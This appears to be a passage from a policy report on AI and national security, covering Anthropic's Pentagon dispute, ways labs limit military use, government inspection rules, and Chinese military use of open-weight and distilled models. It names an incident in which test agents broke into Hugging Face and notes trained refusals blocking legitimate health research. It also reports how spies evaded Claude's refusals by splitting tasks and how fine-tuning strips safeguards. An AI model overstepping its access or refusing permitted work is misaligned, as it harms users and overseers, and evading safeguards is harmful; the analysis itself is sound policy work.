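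Her warning about scope seems right. Every AI company trains its models to do some things and not others, so on the majority's reading every commercial model is a manipulated product. A lawyers' commentary in National Law Review extends the point to ordinary software. A company that can cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" the government its service, and one that can send out updates could manipulate its product. The secretary must still find a significant risk and rule out milder measures, as defenders of the ruling can point out, but courts that defer heavily to the secretary on both conditions will rarely enforce them.

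On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or by all the court's active judges. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, it argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that reaches nearly every contractor. It also argued that the ruling excused Hegseth from the notice the statute requires, conflicted with the court's own decisions on due process and ignored direct evidence of retaliation. The due process argument has some merit, because the same court had ruled in August that the government must normally give a company notice and a chance to reply before labelling it a Chinese military company, and Lin relied on that decision. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's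 own words describe different threats.

The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The forecast is based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

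In late November the request was still pending. Until a court or the department changes it, the procurement designation keeps Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work for it. It is not always clear what counts as that work. A contractor may not know, for instance, whether the ban covers an accounting tool built on Claude that all its staff use, including those on defence work. *National Law Review* expects some contractors to drop Anthropic completely to be safe. For those firms, the surviving designation would have much of the effect that Hegseth intended his unauthorised boycott to have.

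### Contract terms, trained refusals and control of deployment

A company can try to limit military use of its model by contract, by training the model to refuse, or by keeping control of the computers and software through which the customer uses it. The dispute tested all three methods, and each has a serious weakness.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
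| Contract terms | the customer promises not to do certain things | the supplier may never learn of a breach | wording that someone publishes or a court releases |
| Trained refusals | the model declines the request | it may refuse lawful work or miss a disguised request | the public version of the model |
| Control of deployment | the supplier monitors or blocks requests as they arrive | the customer depends on the supplier during operations | very little on a classified network |

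Anthropic mainly relied on contract terms to limit military use of Claude. Military planners know these terms in advance, and the terms do not interfere with the model during a task. But they depend on the customer's honesty. Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude to do, and it supplied the model partly through other companies' platforms. If an analyst had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak or a news report.

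A trained refusal needs no monitoring because it is part of the model, but it is crude. The model receives only a request, not the operation around it, so it cannot reliably tell a lawful search of intelligence files from an unlawful one. The spies who used Claude in 2025 got around its refusals by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces, and an official could do the same unintentionally. Refusals also blocked legitimate requests from the disease researchers at the health agency. The customer can at least look for refusals before deployment by testing the model on realistic tasks.

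Control of deployment is the strongest method, and Starlink is the clearest example. SpaceX could change where the service worked without asking Ukraine or touching the terminals. OpenAI chose a version of this method in its agreement with the department for classified networks, reached on 27 February, hours after Trump's order against Anthropic. In an account it published the next day and soon revised, OpenAI listed limits much like Anthropic's. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes", but said that its models would run only in the cloud, that it would operate its own safety systems around them, and that cleared OpenAI staff would stay involved. It also said it was not supplying models without safety training, which is relevant to the department's request for "minimal refusal rates" in a contract draft.

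The published contract language is weaker than the list of limits suggests. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Department policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, and a defence secretary can rewrite it. The revised text also bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, but this may not cover information on Americans that the department gathers while looking for something else.

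Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the department said about it was false. He was describing a competitor on the day it took over his company's work, so his opinion is weak evidence. But outsiders have no good way to prove him wrong. The government redacted the relevant section when it released the agreement, and no independent party has reported how the safety systems behave on a classified network. Researchers can test the public ChatGPT, but their results may not apply to a version OpenAI has configured for the military.

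Michael argued that Anthropic could interfere with its model during an operation, which it could not do. Yet OpenAI got the contract after describing an arrangement in which it keeps running systems that can block requests. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning seems to apply to OpenAI's arrangement at least as well as to Anthropic's, since a company that can block requests can control how its product works. Whether a safeguard counts as a supply chain risk may therefore depend mostly on whether the secretary trusts the company. This gives labs a reason to avoid disagreeing publicly with the department, and perhaps to describe their limits vaguely.

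### Government control and corporate refusal

The government's case starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can defund or forbid a policy, but neither voters nor Congress chose Amodei or Musk. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the department in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer Joel Thayer concedes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues in a statement published by the institute that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems and also keep a private veto over lawful operations.

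Reliability is a separate argument and probably a better one. A commander planning an attack needs to know that the equipment will work. If each supplier writes and interprets its own list of forbidden uses, a system built from several suppliers' parts may fail for reasons that nobody in the chain of command can predict. Ukraine's experience with Starlink supports this, because its forces had built their operations around a service whose owner could decide, for his own reasons, where to cut it off.

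But that experience supports Anthropic in one respect. Musk's decisions were a problem because Ukraine could not foresee them. Anthropic's two limits had been in writing since the department began using Claude Gov, and the company had no way to switch the service off. A buyer that knows the limits in advance can plan around them or buy from someone else, and the department had three other frontier labs under contract. The need for reliable supply is a good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms, but a much weaker reason to forbid the Treasury to use Claude.

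The first argument for the supplier is that Anthropic trains and tests Claude, so it is likely to know more than a general does about when the model fails. Arms makers routinely tell customers what their products cannot safely do, and an engineer who thinks a weapon will hit the wrong people should not have to sell it for that purpose. This argument works well for autonomous weapons but less well for surveillance, where Anthropic's judgement was more about civil liberties than engineering. The department can also run its own tests, and if they show that a model is reliable enough, the supplier's technical objection becomes much weaker.

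On surveillance, the better argument is that "lawful" may permit too much. Federal agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from commercial data brokers, often without the warrant they would need to demand the same records from a phone company. In the past, the labour of reading such records protected most people. A model that can combine and search them with little effort removes that protection without any change in the law. Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal does not resolve this concern, because the dispute is over practices that may be legal.

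Even if the gap is real, that does not mean a company should fill it. Congress could pass a law on purchased data or on human control of weapons that would bind every supplier and every administration. A contract covers only one company's product, and the department can avoid its limits by switching to another supplier, as it did. Anthropic's refusal may still have had some effect, since OpenAI announced similar limits when it took the work. But a rule that depends on every frontier lab refusing the same thing fails once one of them agrees, and Hegseth told Amodei in February that other vendors had never raised these concerns.

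## What governments may inspect inside a private AI lab

The Pentagon can learn how useful a commercial model is to it by buying access and having people use it. A government that has no contract, or that wants to know about a model not yet on sale, needs either the lab's cooperation or the legal power to demand information. Most existing rules are meant to address accidents, criminals and terrorists, so any information they yield about military potential is largely a by-product.

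### The reporting duty of October 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models. The order relied on the government's power under the Defense Production Act to demand information from industry. Its definition of these "dual-use foundation models" came close to describing latent capability. It covered models that were very good at tasks such as automating cyberattacks or helping non-experts make biological weapons, and models that someone could easily modify to become so, even if the developer had added safeguards against such uses.

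Nobody could quickly test every model against that definition, so the order used computing as a stand-in. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For a language model, engineers estimate the number with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released with open weights in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold, so the duty did not cover one of the strongest open-weight models of its day.

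Companies above the threshold had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and their safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity. Because the reporting requirement for companies covered planned models, officials could learn of a model before it was trained. They would have learned a fair amount about what a lab owned, but the order did not require companies to report how long it would take to adapt a model for military use.

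A company could not lawfully refuse to report, although the Act's small fine was a weak deterrent. A lab might have argued that a standing duty to report on commercial products went beyond the information a president needs to administer the Act, but no court ruled on that. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Trump ended the reporting duty but did not change the Act, so a president could impose a similar one for as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

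### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA

Some testing continued by agreement. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, arranged with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive their major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the models, mainly for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The 2024 agreements did not provide for publishing the results.

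On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The news site PPC Land (2026) calls its logic "structurally identical" to that of the review under Biden's order, which Trump had abolished, since both assume that the government should see powerful models before the public does. But Biden's order required reports on several kinds of risk, while Trump's covers only cyber capability and lets companies choose whether to give the government the model itself.

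The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified set of tests for cyber capability.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides.
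3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect important systems.

An earlier draft set the window at 90 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one unsigned draft would have made vetting mandatory. The final text says that its section on model releases does not authorise a compulsory licence. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

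The NSA is an unusual choice of examiner. It is part of the Department of Defense, and it breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence as well as protecting American ones. The official who decides whether a model is dangerously good at hacking therefore runs an agency that could obviously use such a model in its own work. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Three days after the order, Trump signed a separate memorandum, NSPM-11, directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff.

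No public evidence shows that the NSA has used a test copy for operations. The order places limits on use and disclosure when the government has access, but leaves the details to a framework that the government has kept private. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor, which expected it to resemble the testing already under way. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. On 9 September, a coalition asked the president to publish the framework, in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

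The agencies have good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because published tests can end up in a model's training data and adversaries can learn from them which skills worry the US government. These reasons don't apply to the rules on who may use the model during the 30 days, for what purpose, and what the agencies may keep afterwards.

CAISI would be a more neutral examiner, but it is weak. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The administration has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for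 AI.

### A voluntary scheme beside a compulsory one

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered any use of two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by foreigners, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

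Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) doubts the legal basis. Commerce had told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn Commerce's letter. Rep. Liccardo wrote to the commerce secretary that the action raised important questions for the whole industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

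The episode shows much more about government control than about government knowledge. By public accounts, officials acted after an American company told them that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow method, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. On 26 June Commerce granted certain trusted partners an exemption for Mythos 5. According to DW, it lifted the controls the following week, after Anthropic agreed to measures that included looking for and addressing security risks.

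A lab can still legally refuse an NSA test, but it now knows that the same government can take a model off the market by sending a letter. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. In late June another developer gave officials a preview of its new models. At their request, it released the models first to a small group whose names it shared with the government, though outsiders cannot tell how freely it agreed.

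### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The monitoring should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter other systems in unintended ways.

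The accord has no penalties and no supervising agency. The auditors report to the company's board, and the text does not require anyone to send anything to the government. At a later meeting with administration officials, the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The audits could still produce useful records, which Congress or an agency might later demand. At present, an official would learn almost nothing from the accord about whether a lab has a militarily useful model.

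Two other federal efforts reach further into a lab's internal work. In October NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing. The practices apply particularly to unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they include voluntarily sharing incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA. By contrast, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the Federal Trade Commission will compel testimony and documents in its investigation of several labs. That investigation concerns unfair practices and risks to consumers, so it would find evidence of military potential only by accident.

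### The EU's military exclusion

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states, whose governments wanted to keep control of it. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers a system that a company sells to both an army and a police force.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion refers to AI systems, the finished products, while a separate chapter covers the general-purpose models inside them. A lab that offers such a model in Europe has duties under that chapter whatever an army later does with it. If a defence ministry adapts a commercial model to choose targets, the Act does not cover the targeting system, but the lab must already have documented the original model's design, training process, computing use and test results.

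The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 2023. Llama 3.1 would have been well above the EU threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. The developer must also test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Most leading labs have signed an industry code, though Meta refused, that lists offensive cyber capability and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the risks to assess.

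The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and if they are not enough it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may ask for access through the interface customers use or by further technical means, including source code. It can require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The fine for refusing is up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

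An American lab can therefore decline to show a new model to the NSA, but if it sells the model in Europe, it cannot lawfully withhold the model's documentation from EU officials. Those officials would learn the model's size and its performance on dangerous tasks, which is useful evidence of latent capability. But they must keep trade secrets confidential and have no mandate under the EU AI Act to assess military power, so a European defence ministry would probably learn little about American models this way.

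### State disclosure laws

Two American states require more openness from frontier labs than the federal government does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessment. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

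California, unlike the federal government, also requires large developers to send its emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. This gives the state some limited information about models that a lab has built but not released. However, the developer writes the summary itself, and the law gives the office no power to test the model.

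Two provisions limit what a reader could learn about military uses. Developers may remove material from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a lab need not discuss what might happen if the Pentagon used its model as intended.

| Rule | What a government learns | Legal power | May the company refuse? |
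| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | training plans, custody of weights, test results, large clusters | Defense Production Act | no |
| Executive Order 14409 | cyber capability before release | none | yes |
| White House accord | little, since reports go to the board | none | yes |
| EU AI Act | design, computing, test results, incidents; direct testing if needed | EU regulation | only by leaving the European market |
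| California's law | risk plans, incidents, summaries on internal use | state statute | no |
| New York's law (from 2027) | risk plans and incidents | state statute | no |

### What the rules leave unseen

Labs use their best models internally before selling them, sometimes for months, and no government has a general right to test a model at that stage. Trump's order counts its 30 days back from a planned release to trusted partners, so it sets no date for a model that a lab keeps for its own staff. The EU law exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, though the early notification gives the Commission some warning. This gap matters because a state in a hurry could ask for the unreleased model. A model can also do damage before any of these processes begins, as happened in July when agents from an internal test broke into Hugging Face.

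Military versions are even harder for outsiders to examine. The department that ordered one can test it, but the EU law excludes systems built only for defence, and California's excludes lawful federal use. The public learned only through a lawsuit that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates". Even a regulator with full access to the civilian product would not know how often the military version refuses requests.

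None of the rules covers how quickly a lab could adapt a model for military use. A government test measures one version of a model at one time, usually to decide whether it is safe to release to the public. Estimating conversion time requires other facts, such as how long the lab took to build its last government version, how many cleared engineers it employs, how much computing power it could divert from customers, and whether a platform like Maven is ready to receive the model. A lab could report most of these as numbers. The 2023 order provided a legal means of requesting them, and the survey power it relied on would suit this purpose better than a safety law.

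### Would wider access do more good than harm?

Leading labs have asked for some compulsory inspection. In June, OpenAI called for a law requiring CAISI to test the most powerful models before release, and Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear statutory process. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed mandatory reviews under the Energy Department. The Decoder notes that compulsory testing would also favour large, rich companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. These effects are a reason to examine OpenAI's proposal closely, but they do not make voluntary testing adequate. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

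The risk of exposing trade secrets is a stronger objection to some forms of access than to others. An examiner who sends a model questions learns what it can do but little about how to build it. One who reads training records or source code learns the methods a competitor would most want, as Allied inspectors did when they toured German aircraft factories in the 1920s. Testing how easily an army could remove a model's refusals poses an intermediate risk, because the examiner has to fine-tune the model or ask the lab to do it. The lab could run that test on its own machines under supervision, so that the weights stay there.

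Leaks are the more worrying risk. The Congressional Research Service points out that gathering model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems would make those systems a target. A foreign intelligence service could learn from a stolen test report which lab to steal from and what it would gain. This is a reason to let agencies examine models on the lab's premises and keep only short conclusions, although conclusions alone are harder for Congress or a court to check.

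Inspection may also speed up the military use it is supposed to monitor. Vaynman and Volpe worried about what a foreign inspector learns, but here the inspector is the home government. A classified report that a model can break into hardened networks is close to a recommendation that the NSA acquire it. The 30-day window gives the agency a head start over the hospitals and banks that the order is meant to protect. NSPM-11 pushes agencies to adopt the best models, so the testers and the people who want the product may soon work in the same building.

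NSA testing probably speeds military adoption only modestly in the United States. Anthropic had models on classified networks in 2024, and the Pentagon signed with four labs in 2025, long before the NSA had any formal testing role. Approvals, data connections and contract disputes held the military back much more than not knowing what the models could do. Giving the tests to a properly funded civilian agency, with a published rule on what it may pass to the NSA, would reduce the conflict of interest and only slightly limit what the government learns. CAISI would need far more than $10 million a year to do that work, and some independence from the White House.

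## Chinese military use of commercial and open-weight models

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can get many of the models that Chinese labs build, and it may rarely need to compel the labs to hand them over. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, so the PLA can download and adapt those models without anyone's consent. Chinese law also gives companies much less room to refuse their government than American law does, which let Anthropic refuse the Pentagon's terms and then challenge its punishment in court.

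### Military-civil fusion and the power to compel

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to join the civilian and defence economies so that each can draw on the other's technology. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for the Georgetown University research centre CSET, traces the policy's origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced fusion itself in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defence policy. Deng mainly wanted defence firms to help the civilian economy, while Xi also wants civilian technology to strengthen the army. Officials now use the phrase less often in public, but McFaul and colleagues think the goals for the defence sector have stayed the same.

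Two laws support the claim that companies cannot refuse. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian equipment, facilities and premises, but only after it has ordered a mobilisation and if its own reserves fall short. The US Congress let a similar power expire in 1953. The Chinese law cannot explain what the PLA buys in peacetime, and its wording suits trucks and ships better than model weights.

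China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which also applies in peacetime, requires organisations and citizens to support and assist state intelligence work. According to *AI Company DeepSeek Funnels American User Data to Red China* (2025), an article in the conservative American magazine The Federalist, the US Department of Homeland Security reads the law as compelling all Chinese firms to do so. Even on that reading, the law covers intelligence work, so it would apply more clearly to a lab's records of its users than to an order to build a targeting system. In practice these limits may matter little, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and a company there could hardly bring a case like Anthropic's.

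### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

To find out who supplies the PLA with AI, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They identified the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a subset by hand. They then looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts.

| Type of supplier | Value of contracts | Average contract |
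| --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

A nontraditional vendor here is any company that does not report state ownership. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but most of the money went to state-owned firms. Eleven of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned or defence-linked research institutions. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts and CETC, a state-owned electronics conglomerate, won 90, while the most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20. The definition is also loose, since some of the companies that meet it almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

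Nearly half a century after Deng's first reforms, civilian firms have a modest share of published procurement. McFaul and colleagues say that attempts to open defence procurement to competition have had mixed success, and that it is unclear whether fusion policy brought the newer firms in. The firms had commercial reasons to bid. A first public contract can lead to secret ones with better margins, and The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the state also offers subsidies and tax incentives.

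This evidence does not show that a Chinese company could safely refuse the state. A list of bidders includes only willing companies, so it would not show whether a firm had refused a private request. But the state would have less need to advertise for its best civilian engineers if it could readily order them to do the work.

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, sees military-civil fusion as more formidable. He argues that China's institutions are built to shorten the path from a commercial technique to military use, and that this matters more than having the best models. His argument describes the institutions' purpose, not how well they work. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 articles by Chinese officers, engineers and academics, and found that many of the writers worried that the PLA was behind the American military in fielding AI.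 The articles date from 2020 to 2022, though, before the current models existed.

### Meta's Llama, 2024

The best-known early case is ChatBIT, a question-answering model built on an American one, Meta's open-weight Llama. Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described it in a June 2024 paper that Reuters reported on that November. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, intending it to help with intelligence and operational decisions. They claimed that ChatBIT beat some models about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone was using ChatBIT.

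Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, and the company said the PLA had no permission to use the model. Meta could do little else, because the PLA could run Llama without a Meta account or access to Meta's servers. Within days, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, but it kept the ban on use by the PLA.

ChatBIT is about as weak as Palantir's promotional video as evidence of military power, but it is much better evidence about whether open-weight models can be controlled. The researchers needed a downloaded model, a modest dataset and some computing time. Outsiders learned of the work only because the researchers chose to publish it.

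### DeepSeek and Qwen in military tenders

Chinese labs were soon making good models that the PLA could use. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. That October, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported that the Chinese military had requested tools based on DeepSeek's models in dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months. By June 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) counted at least seven Chinese developers whose systems it thought posed serious security challenges for the United States.

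*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes several such requests from 2025. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) reports others, from an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives.

| Date of request | Model | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | use on a military office network, with local adaptation |
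| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | a cyber training range capable of "intelligent attack" |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | translation, drafting documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | servers for a command system |

The March 2025 request came about two months after R1's release, which is quick for any army, although the unit had only stated its requirements. The House committees also cite a 10 July notice for a DeepSeek cyber range with the same "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" functions. It may belong to the same project, so the two notices should not count as separate capabilities.

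*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) is the broadest study of what the PLA wants from AI. The researchers gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, used a small OpenAI model to translate them and extract details, and read a large subset themselves. The PLA asked for software to predict social unrest, make deepfakes, track objects underwater and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. It wants decision aids partly because its leaders distrust its officers' judgement. None of the requests was for a major weapon. Budgets were mostly small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver.

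Before such a request leads to a working system, a company has to win the contract, deliver a product, get it through testing, and get it to a unit that finds it useful. Award notices show that a company won the contract, but neither they nor the requests show whether the later steps happened. Probasco and colleagues say they do not know whether the PLA got workable systems. The short deadlines and low prices suggest that the PLA expected many projects to fail. There are no public accounts of a Chinese system comparable to those of analysts using Claude in Maven during a war.

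The sample is also skewed in ways that are hard to correct. The PLA publishes these notices largely to attract companies outside the traditional defence industry, so they probably over-represent cheap experiments, and the most serious work may be classified. The notices have since gone offline, and Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual documents because the material is sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check their interpretation of the notices.

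A PLA tender that names DeepSeek does not show that the company agreed to it. Many PLA tenders require bidders to have operated for at least three years, a requirement that DeepSeek, founded in 2023, could not have met at the time. But an older contractor could install DeepSeek's published model without contacting the company. The evidence for a direct link to the military is stronger for Zhipu. According to IANS, the House committees found that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

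The committees' report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on 20 November, is mainly a warning to American firms that use Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists classified briefings among the report's sources, and the report has a classified annex. Outsiders cannot test the Zhipu finding, and even if it is accurate, a series of visits could have been for anything from a sales meeting to joint work on cyberattacks.

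### Copying from American models

Chinese military researchers have also used distillation, training smaller models on the answers of models whose weights they do not have. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the subject. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of them, and Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen military cases.

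In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber unit in Beijing, considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. According to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that monitors social media.

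Distillation also lets a model run on small hardware. Головне в Україні's *Китайські військові використовували моделі OpenAI та Anthropic для розвитку оборонного ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report, describes how China's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image model to fit on a drone. The drone could then navigate and help choose targets after losing its radio link. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science ran a target-recognition model on tactical equipment in a simulated naval operation.

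Reuters and Cheung were looking for distillation, so their collection shows that it happens in military institutions but not how common it is. Most of the results are research papers, and a demonstration in a paper, like a tender, does not show that a system was fielded. Experts told Reuters that a distilled model picks up particular skills from its teacher rather than the teacher's general ability. Those skills may be enough for an army that wants a drone to recognise ships. The researchers still found GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku useful, although both were far from the frontier by 2025.

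Anthropic says it does not sell Claude in China or to companies that Beijing controls, and that it monitors for this kind of extraction. It has some chance of detecting it because every question passes through its servers. But a request to summarise code looks the same whether it is part of an extraction effort or comes from an ordinary customer, and a new model trained on the answers can run without Claude's safeguards.

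### Published weights and the lag behind the frontier

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up even that chance. Contract terms and control of deployment depend on a continuing connection to the customer, and anyone who holds the weights can remove trained refusals by fine-tuning. The developer also cannot recall the model or find out how many copies exist. Luong reports more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on the sharing site Hugging Face, but that count would not include copies on closed military networks.

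Publishing a model's weights therefore lets any military adapt it. The PLA can use Llama, for example, and the Pentagon could use Qwen. Militaries can't get the newest closed models this way, so the value of this access depends largely on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Estimates of the lag vary with the models compared. The Modern War Institute essay says that open-weight models are three months behind the best models and that frontier capabilities reach consumer-grade hardware within a year. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. For cyber tasks, the most relevant figure is the lag of four to seven months that the UK AI Security Institute found in mid-2026.

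The institute estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7)), and one seven months ahead can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would be due between August and November that is as good at hacking as the first Mythos Preview of April 2026.

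These estimates compare only models that outsiders have been allowed to test. Labs use stronger ones internally, so the American government might be able to obtain a larger lead than estimated. Even if the lag is short, the PLA may not be able to use models as much as the United States can, because running a large model for many hours takes computing power, which the PLA may find harder to get than the weights.

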